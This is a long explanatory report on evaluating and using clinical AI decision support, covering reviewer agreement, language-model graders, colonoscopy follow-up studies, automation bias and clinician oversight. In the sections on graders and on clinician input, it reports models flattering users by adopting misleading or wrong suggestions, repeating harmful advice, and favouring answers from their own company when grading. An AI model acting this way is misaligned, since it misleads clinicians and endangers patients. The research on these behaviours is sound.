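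Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome, though these records might not include patients who went elsewhere. The review had no comparison group without the tool. Only 14 of the patients were 60 or older and only 39 had a cardiovascular complaint, so the review provides little evidence about long-term follow-up.

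Penda had earlier checked 100 random cases itself and found no unsafe advice, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). If 7.8% of advice is harmful, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about 3 times in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the first auditors used a stricter definition of "unsafe". If they counted only major concerns, a sample of 100 would contain none about 8% of the time. A vendor who reports no unsafe advice in 100 cases has shown only that the rate is probably below 3% by the vendor's own definition of "unsafe".

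### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose two doctors each rate the same 100 recommendations.

| | Second doctor: safe | Second doctor: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: safe | 85 | 5 |
| First doctor: unsafe | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each doctor calls 90% of the recommendations safe, so they would often agree even if they rated at random. Both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the doctors achieved:

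kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, 0.44 is "moderate", but the panel shouldn't rely on that label, because kappa depends on how common unsafe advice is. If the doctors had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe recommendations and disagreed on the other ten, with each doctor calling five of them unsafe, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.88 for the original table. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, so whether a review passes a target such as 0.6 could be largely luck.

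The table is more useful than any of these summaries. When one doctor called a recommendation unsafe, the other agreed only half the time. If both doctors must agree, 5% of the recommendations count as unsafe; if one is enough, 15% do. If the panel had decided beforehand to refuse any system with more than 10% unsafe advice, its decision would depend on how it counted the ten recommendations on which the doctors disagreed.

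The panel should therefore read those ten first. One doctor may have overlooked a drug interaction, in which case the other is right. Or one may have counted a missing follow-up date as unsafe while the other didn't. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models that compared two groups of physicians, found that difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left details such as the follow-up plan implicit. A clearer rule in the rubric would fix this kind of disagreement, and the doctors should then rate a fresh set of recommendations. They may also disagree about whether, for example, a woman of 84 should have another colonoscopy. No rubric will settle that, and the panel should record both views. Until it has sorted the ten, it seems wise to plan for 15%.

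### Language models as graders

Officers used AI Consult in 36,670 consultations during the three-month Kenyan study, far more than doctors could read. A second language model could grade them all, and researchers have tried this approach widely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. They compared raw agreement between model graders and experts in 13 of the studies, and it ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

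Graders do best when the questions are specific. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a grader agreed with trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. Wu and colleagues used a grader to match each answer to their list of actions, and its kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. But physicians had already decided which actions mattered, so the grader only had to check whether each answer included them.

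A grader has more trouble deciding by itself what good advice should contain. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, found that the grader agreed with a senior ophthalmologist less on completeness (kappa 0.44) than on accuracy (kappa 0.79). The lower agreement on completeness is a serious weakness if most severe errors are omissions.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, asked what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a language model as grader. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on German clinical texts. With a well-performing grader for each task, 57% of the quality ratings still changed, and the grader missed 10% of the major or critical errors. The grader that caught the most errors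 also raised many false alarms. Graders favoured text written by other models. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 85% of comparisons, and the grader did in 66%.

Stronger commercial models may do better, but they also seem to be lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answer anyway. The same models then graded whether the answers dealt properly with the missing information. On a sample of 50 answers, the models approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so part of the gap between the models and the stricter clinician is a disagreement between clinicians. Models also tended to give higher grades to answers from their own company's model. The study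 is small, and many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which made it obvious that something was missing.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of several models came closer to an expert panel's scores than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases. Pakull and colleagues found no such benefit from combining models.

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a grader's judgments with physicians' separately for each criterion, which seems right because the results vary so much. A panel might then use the grader to judge correctness and have people judge completeness. The panel should choose a grader from a different company than the model that writes the advice, and repeat the comparison whenever either model changes.

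The grader is best used to choose which comments people read first. If 250 of 10,000 comments (2.5%) contain a major error, a grader that catches 90% of those 250 still misses 25, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of the comments it passed.

### Follow-up dates after bowel polyps

Some follow-up advice is easier to check because a guideline gives the answer. An example is the date of the next colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) after a doctor removes polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The guideline sets this date largely from the number, size and type of polyps.

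Language models have improved quickly at recommending when patients should have their next colonoscopy. In *Comparing ChatGPT3.5 and Bard recommendations for colonoscopy intervals*, GPT-3.5 matched a panel of specialists in 60% of 549 cases and Google's Bard in 50%. In *Use of Large Language Models to Determine the Surveillance Colonoscopy Interval*, Acharya, Mehta and colleagues gave GPT-4o the US guideline and 1,000 sets of reports in early 2025, and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4o was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 88.2% for patients with four or more polyps. More capable models have been released since, so these figures are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

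In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to extract the facts about each polyp from the reports. The model was Phi-4, a fairly small one from Microsoft. Ordinary computer code then applied the British guideline to set the date of any follow-up colonoscopy. A doctor who disagrees with the result can see whether the model misread a report or the code applied the wrong rule. The advice was correct for 96 of 100 patients at one NHS trust and 93 of 100 at another.

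The few errors mattered. At the first trust, 23 patients needed an early check, which the guideline sets at two to six months, because a large polyp might not have been fully removed. The system failed to recommend this check for three of them. The published figures imply that it scheduled two of these patients for follow-up in three years and gave the third no follow-up. The overall accuracy of 96% doesn't show how serious these errors were, so the rubric needs a separate rating for severity.

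The researchers also compared the system's advice with what the first trust had booked for 127 patients. A gastroenterologist read each patient's full record and found that 32 (25%) belonged on a different pathway, for example because of bowel cancer. For the other 95, the system's advice matched the gastroenterologist's in 88 cases and the trust's bookings matched it in 75. Follow-up was too late or missing for 3 patients under the system's advice and for 13 under the trust's bookings. The system could therefore catch many forgotten appointments, though the advice and the bookings were both judged against the opinion of a single gastroenterologist. A stronger language model alone would not have helped the 32 patients who belonged on other pathways, because the system received only the latest colonoscopy and laboratory reports.

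## Deciding with the AI's output on a single patient

The gastroenterologist in the bowel study read each patient's full record and caught what the software missed. A clinician who uses an approved system has a similar job, which is to check whether anything about a patient makes the output unreliable for that patient. The clinician can do this in six steps.

1. Form a view and note it before looking at the output. One line is enough, such as "low risk, see her in two weeks".
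2. Read the output and its limits: which outcome it predicts, over what time, from which data, and when the software last calculated it.
3. Look for facts the system lacked. Ask the patient, examine her and check which tablets she really takes.
4. Compare the two views and find out what explains any difference.
5. Decide with the patient.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it.

For many decisions, these steps take a minute or two, and they are worth the time when a mistake could do lasting harm. A clinician doesn't need to write down a first view before booking an overdue eye check. Urgent symptoms come before all the steps, because a patient with chest pain needs help now, whatever score the AI gives her.

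At step 4, the clinician can also adapt the advice instead of following or rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases and advice from a system that did badly on such cases. Its single recommendation was the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, versus 47.1% without advice, though the difference could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many chose something close to it, such as a slightly different dose of fluid, and these choices were right far more often than choices further away. Physicians given lists of options to consider or avoid, which were meant to leave them freer, did no better than without advice.

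The reason recorded at step 6 should be a fact about the patient, because a note like "AI agrees" doesn't show whether the doctor looked again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed their classification because the AI had highlighted something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

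### Looking at the output before or after forming a view

Step 1 is meant to reduce anchoring, in which the first opinion a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made pathology professionals anchor more strongly on an AI's output. However, experiments that varied the order don't show that judging before seeing the AI's output leads to more accurate decisions.

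Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. The physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while the others scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Among those who judged first, seeing the AI's opinion was followed by higher scores on these questions in 52 cases and lower scores in 12.

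In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior hormone specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases, then revised their answers after seeing suggestions from an AI system called PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw the suggestions from the start. The two groups had similar accuracy, but the doctors who judged first ended up agreeing with PULSE more closely. If forming a view first protected their independence, one would expect them to agree with it less. The difference may come from who took part, since there were only 11 doctors and only one group included residents.

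Judging first also has a drawback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that people keep giving weight to their own first assessment even when the AI is often more accurate. Writing that assessment down could make a doctor more inclined to defend it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than in a sequential hand-off. A hand-off may not include an independent first view, so this is only indirect evidence against step 1.

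The better argument for having clinicians write down their own view first is that it shows what the AI changed. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether the clinician would have made the same mistake unaided. Patients also seem to like doctors to judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the scenario made an independent assessment before looking at the output. Judging first seems a sensible default for an experienced clinician with a familiar problem, but a trainee facing a rare disease may do better to look earlier. Residents in Huang and colleagues' study averaged 23% unaided, and the three who had PULSE from the start reached 49% to 62%.

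### Telling the system one's opinion

A clinician may be tempted to type their own view of a case into an AI system and ask whether it is right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how such input changes the system's answers. The Stanford-led team gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight language models, which differed partly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each version received each case in three ways: alone, with an expert's possible diagnoses and next steps, and with misleading ones. The misleading input left out the correct diagnosis and suggested steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take. The team ran each combination 20 times and told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

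All 21 model versions listed the correct diagnosis more often when given the expert's input, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. With the misleading input, the rate fell by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant for 14 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rates for the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro barely fell.

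The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated 246 of these by how much harm they could do, and the table shows the average share the models repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Based on the last column, one possible safeguard is software that runs the model several times and shows only the recommendations that appear in most runs. This would remove most of the harmful recommendations and keep about 73% of the helpful ones.

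Arguing with a model is a poor test of who is right. When a clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up its wrong answer every time, but it also gave up a correct answer 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong, so it resisted good corrections as well as bad ones. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, still adopted a differing answer 14.4% of the time when it supposedly came from a specialist and 3.5% when it came from a medical student. A consultant who mentions her job title may therefore get more agreement without being more correct.

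Clinicians should therefore write down their first view where the system cannot read it, get the system's advice on the facts alone, and only then discuss any difference. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list first. If the clinician has to include their opinion, it helps to express doubt about it. In all three models they tested, a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. In GPT-5, however, it did not reliably stop the most dangerous suggestions.

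AI Consult takes the officer's note as input, which may already contain a diagnosis and a treatment, and it sometimes endorsed a wrong treatment. A developer could have such a tool comment on the symptoms and findings before it receives the plan.

### What explanations help with

AICare is a Chinese system for follow-up care that shows clinicians the reasons for its risk predictions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 13 kidney clinicians and three obstetricians. The kidney group, which included nurses and students, estimated the risk that dialysis patients would die within a year. The obstetricians estimated the risk of preterm birth in women expecting more than one baby. Each participant judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary digital summary.

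AICare showed a curve of the patient's predicted risk over successive visits and a list of the factors that most affected the prediction. Clicking on a factor, such as albumin, added its history to the curve. It also showed a short summary written by a language model and a chart comparing the patient with others.

Participants found the work less demanding with AICare (42 on a 100-point workload scale, compared with 47 without it) and felt more confident (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy, which the researchers analysed for eight kidney clinicians, rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but that is only four more correct answers out of 40 and could easily be due to chance. Because the gain in confidence is clearer than the gain in accuracy, AICare's use needs monitoring.

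Screen recordings of 12 participants showed that senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors and more often compared past trends with current results. The researchers conclude that seniors tested the system's logic, while juniors used the system to structure their thinking. With AICare, the senior kidney clinicians got six more answers right out of 25, and the juniors got two fewer right out of 15. This is weak evidence about novices, because each comparison included only three juniors. The list of participants also suggests that two of the three were nurses with more than ten years' experience, so the study may have compared doctors with nurses as much as experts with beginners.

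The interviews are more informative. One doctor, who usually watched albumin and potassium, said the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone made her think more widely. Another lost trust when the summary mentioned a digestive disease that, according to the record, the patient didn't have. In both cases the explanation pointed to something the clinician could check.

Explanations are much worse at protecting people from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how 46 physicians responded to advice with and without citations. When advice had a supporting citation, physicians who were initially wrong accepted correct advice 77% of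 the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% without one. The cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways, but a citation shouldn't reassure anyone who hasn't opened it.

### What the clinician adds, and what agreement is worth

In several trials, the AI alone did at least as well as clinicians did with its help. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right answer among their top three diagnoses 37.2% of the time unaided and 57.5% with AI, while GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. A critic could reasonably ask why the clinician should make the final decision.

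How best to decide with an AI's output depends on who has which facts about the patient. In a written case, someone has already questioned the patient, examined her and chosen what to include. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with AI assistance.

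That conclusion seriously challenges the six steps, and step 3 is the best reply to it. The strongest ground for an override is a fact that the system lacked or got wrong, such as the patient having stopped her tablets, or a preference of the patient's. A clinician who changes an 8% risk to 12% on a hunch about blood tests the model already used may well make the estimate less accurate.

The same reasoning shows why agreement between a clinician and an AI can be weak evidence. Suppose each is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they instead read the same record and share three-quarters of their errors, both are right 75% of the time and both are wrong 15% of the time. When they agree, they are then right only 83% of the time (75/90),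 three percentage points more often than either alone. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* similarly points out that human arbitration can correct an AI's errors on eye photographs only where the human readers don't share them. If the medication list is wrong, calling the patient is more useful than having another reader check the list.

### When a care team should decide

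One clinician can decide alone when the decision is within their competence, is easy to reverse and would do little harm if wrong. That covers most repeat blood tests and routine appointments. A team should decide when a mistake could be grave or permanent, when the treatment involves more than one specialty, or when different people know different things about the patient. A team should also decide when a clinician and the AI disagree about something serious and the reason is still unclear after step 3.

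The team can start as an evaluation panel does, with each member noting a view before anyone speaks. Members then share facts before opinions and identify what they disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, someone checks it. If they disagree about how likely something is, a test may settle it, or a short wait with a clear plan for what to do if the patient gets worse. If they disagree about what matters most, such as a longer life or fewer hospital visits, the patient's view should count most. If they still disagree, the clinician responsible for the patient decides and records the dissent. If waiting is dangerous, the team should take the safer step that it can still reverse.

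The AI's output should not count as a vote. The team also should not simply take a majority, because two people who have read the same record could outvote the one person who has spoken to the patient.

### A woman just home after heart failure

In this invented case, a 76-year-old woman went home five days ago after a hospital stay for heart failure. The clinic visits patients early if their predicted risk of returning to hospital within 30 days is 15% or more. The nurse has phoned her, and the physician has read her notes.

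| | First view | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8% risk, so a routine appointment in two weeks | Diagnoses, blood tests and past admissions, last updated at discharge |
| Physician | About 15%, so a blood test within a week | Her kidney function was getting worse when she left hospital |
| Nurse | About 30%, so a visit tomorrow | She paused for breath in the middle of sentences |

The nurse phones again instead of averaging the three figures. The average, about 18%, would have led to an early visit but would not have explained why the woman was breathless. She has gained two kilograms in three days. She stopped her water tablets because the hospital's list used an unfamiliar name, and the daughter who usually sorts her tablets is away.

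The physician and the nurse now agree that someone must assess the woman today, whatever the score, but they still disagree about where. The physician prefers the emergency department, while the nurse thinks a home visit is safe because the woman is comfortable at rest. They explain both options to her. She wants to stay at home but will go to hospital if the visit shows that she needs to. The physician, who is responsible for her care, agrees on condition that the nurse arrives within two hours, checks her oxygen and blood pressure, takes a blood sample, and calls from the house before the woman restarts any tablets.

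The record might read: "Score 8%, overridden. Seen today for breathlessness, 2 kg weight gain and missed water tablets, none of which the score includes. Emergency department offered; patient prefers home visit and accepts transfer if worse."

The 8% estimate may have been correct for patients with the same record, about eight in 100 of whom return to hospital, but she had become more likely to return than most of them. If she now stays out of hospital, that won't show that the override was unnecessary, because the visit may have prevented her return.

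### Telling a patient the risk

In the earlier example, a woman's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 12% without a blood pressure drug and 9% with it. Her doctor could say, "Out of 100 women like you, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without this tablet, and about 9 will with it."

This gives her absolute numbers. The doctor could also truthfully say that the tablet cuts her risk by a quarter, but that sounds like more than three women in 100. In a 2011 Cochrane review, Elie Akl and colleagues found that people judged a benefit to be larger, and were more easily persuaded by it, when it was presented as a relative reduction. The doctor should also describe side effects per 100 women over a stated time, so that the patient can compare them with the benefit. A drawing of 100 figures with 12 coloured in may help if she finds numbers difficult.

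The doctor has to say the time span aloud, because a 12% risk over ten years is very different from a 12% risk within a few months. She also has to check that the model estimates the patient's risk without treatment, not the patient's risk under past care.

The doctor has two kinds of uncertainty to explain. Nobody can know whether the patient will be among the 12, and the 12 is itself an estimate. If the local data check supports it, the doctor can say the true figure is probably between 10 and 15. Reading "12.3%" from the screen suggests more precision than the model has.

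The words "high risk" can mislead even more than the numbers. An invitation to the heart check could say that about 95 of every 100 people with a high score do not have atrial fibrillation, and that the check is meant to find the other five.

The patient can decline the tablet, the test or even hearing the number. The doctor should ask before giving her the number, and explain what will happen if she says no, such as another blood pressure check in six months. The doctor can also ask her to put the choice in her own words, to check whether the explanation worked. If she declines something the AI recommended, the doctor should record that the choice was hers. Otherwise anyone who later counts overrides will mistake it for a clinician disagreeing with the AI.

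## Testing whether human review catches errors

Hospitals often treat an AI system as safe because a clinician must approve its output. Approval protects patients only if the clinician notices incorrect outputs and leaves correct ones alone. A panel can measure how often clinicians do each.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. For example, a doctor might book a routine visit because the score is 8%, although the patient is struggling for breath. Undue rejection is the opposite mistake, as when a doctor dismisses a correct drug warning because the last three were wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

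### Counting what reviewers catch

In an invented test, clinicians review 200 AI recommendations, and specialists later establish which were right.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| AI wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

If changing a right output always makes the decision wrong, and all 12 changes to wrong outputs correct them, the final decision is right in 172 cases, or 86%, compared with 85% for the AI alone. In that case, the clinicians corrected 12 of the AI's 30 errors, left 18 uncorrected, and added 10 new ones.

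Many hospitals would look only at the override rate, which is 11% here (22 of 200). Review could be excellent or harmful and still produce that rate.

| Clinic | Right outputs changed | Wrong outputs corrected | Override rate | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 22 | 11% | 96% |
| B (the example) | 10 | 12 | 11% | 86% |
| C | 22 | 0 | 11% | 74% |

A fall in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking its output.

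Whether review helps also depends on how accurate the AI is. The clinicians in the example change about 6% of right outputs and correct 40% of wrong ones. If the vendor improves the AI until it is right in 190 of 200 cases, and the clinicians keep their habits, they will correct 4 errors and add about 11. The final decision will be right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 95% for the AI alone. At these rates, review adds more errors than it corrects once the AI is right more than about 87% of the time. This comparison counts all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the 12 errors corrected in the original example were dangerous drug doses and the 10 added were needless blood tests, the review was well worthwhile.

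Thirty wrong outputs are also too few for a firm answer. 60% got through, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. A panel can add more wrong outputs by planting them in past cases, but it should never plant them in the care of live patients. It should also keep them fairly rare, since clinicians who find every third output wrong will probably become more suspicious than they are at work.

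The table doesn't show what the clinicians would have decided alone. A panel can find out by asking them to answer both before and after they see the output, and then calculating two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, among those where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician keeps their own answer, among those where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports relative AI reliance of 64.3% (110 of 171) and relative self-reliance of 64.6% (31 of 48) for 46 physicians answering questions about skin disease. The physicians didn't accept every AI answer, but when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct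 answer about a third of the time.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

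Training physicians in AI doesn't seem to make them immune to its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a trial, first posted in 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The group with the errors did significantly worse. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

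Other experiments suggest that the danger is smaller, or at least harder to measure, than these two imply. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion in 51 consultations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In other consultations, the AI ran in the background where physicians could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the physicians made the same mistake in 19 (40%). The difference between the two rates, which would indicate automation bias, could be due to chance. Some cases mislead both people and software, so without a hidden comparison, evaluators will blame the AI for mistakes that a panel's doctors would have made anyway.

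The choice of denominator also matters. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made a harmful switch to a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so it misled the pathologists in about 10% of the cases where it could have. This is still far better than the result of the mammogram experiment. The pathologists saw a wrong answer about once in 44 observations, which is closer to what a good system would give them in practice than the mammogram experiment's 12 in 40.

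Clinicians also differ in how much they rely on AI. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they rated them less trustworthy on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and little on AI. Hospitals can't rely on choosing sceptics as reviewers to catch AI errors, because in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an incorrect AI classification of patients swayed most physicians' treatment decisions, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was.

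There is little evidence from real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests there was little copying, but the trial did not plant errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

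### Warnings and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

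It is less clear why the physicians did better. Three language models from other families produced the ratings, so a red light gave the physicians new information about which cases were wrong, as a second opinion would. The gain may have come from that information rather than from greater vigilance. This hardly matters to a hospital if the lights work, but a poster reminding staff that AI makes mistakes might achieve much less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) offers evidence that warnings can help, but its experiments used an invented disease task.

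The form of the advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms, including the mistakes it naturally made. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's. The ranges reflect separate results for cases with sound and faulty explanations.

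| What radiologists saw | Matched a right AI diagnosis | Matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and justified | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, while the other two forms made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw a diagnosis alone resisted wrong ones about as well as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning seems mainly to have made people more likely to accept good advice. The ranked list did worst, perhaps because five options look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking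 of a sixth. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form, so the right-hand column is based on very few cases, and they differ from row to row.

### How reliance changes with use

All these experiments tested clinicians over a few cases or a single session. A nurse who has seen a score every morning for a year may treat it differently from one seeing it for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

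They divide the effect of an AI system into parts that a trial can estimate separately:

- The immediate effect is the change in results when someone uses the AI for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, and is what a hospital gets in the long run.
- The skilling effect is the difference between people who lose the AI after using it and people who never had it.

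Suppose an AI improves a hospital's decisions by eight percentage points when clinicians first use it, but the habits they form over the next year make those decisions ten points worse. The decisions are then two points worse than they would be without the AI, but a one-day test at the start would have shown an eight-point gain.

Habit doesn't always make results worse, though. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, clinicians make yes-or-no decisions and gradually come to agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time and long use makes agreement 20 percentage points more likely, accuracy rises by 14 points (0.20 × (0.85 − 0.15)). The clinicians miss more of the AI's errors, but this is outweighed because they also overrule it less often when it is right. Growing automation bias can therefore improve a hospital's overall figures, which is a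 good reason to count missed errors separately.

A common trial design shows the AI's output for a random half of each clinician's cases. Clinicians then build up only half the habit, so in this example the trial would understate the long-run effect by seven points. If clinicians instead grow tired of false alarms and start to ignore the AI, the same design overstates its benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. This design separates all four effects but needs many clinicians. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 clinicians to estimate the overall effect more accurately than the common design when the bias was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Their results come from mathematics and simulation and assume an AI that gives a single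 fixed recommendation, so they don't measure how fast real clinicians change. A single clinic could still repeat its planted-error test after three months and after a year, and include a few new staff each time for comparison.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can only catch errors that they would recognise without help. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that this ability may fade. They studied colonoscopies done without AI at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot polyps. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of these examinations before the clinics began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

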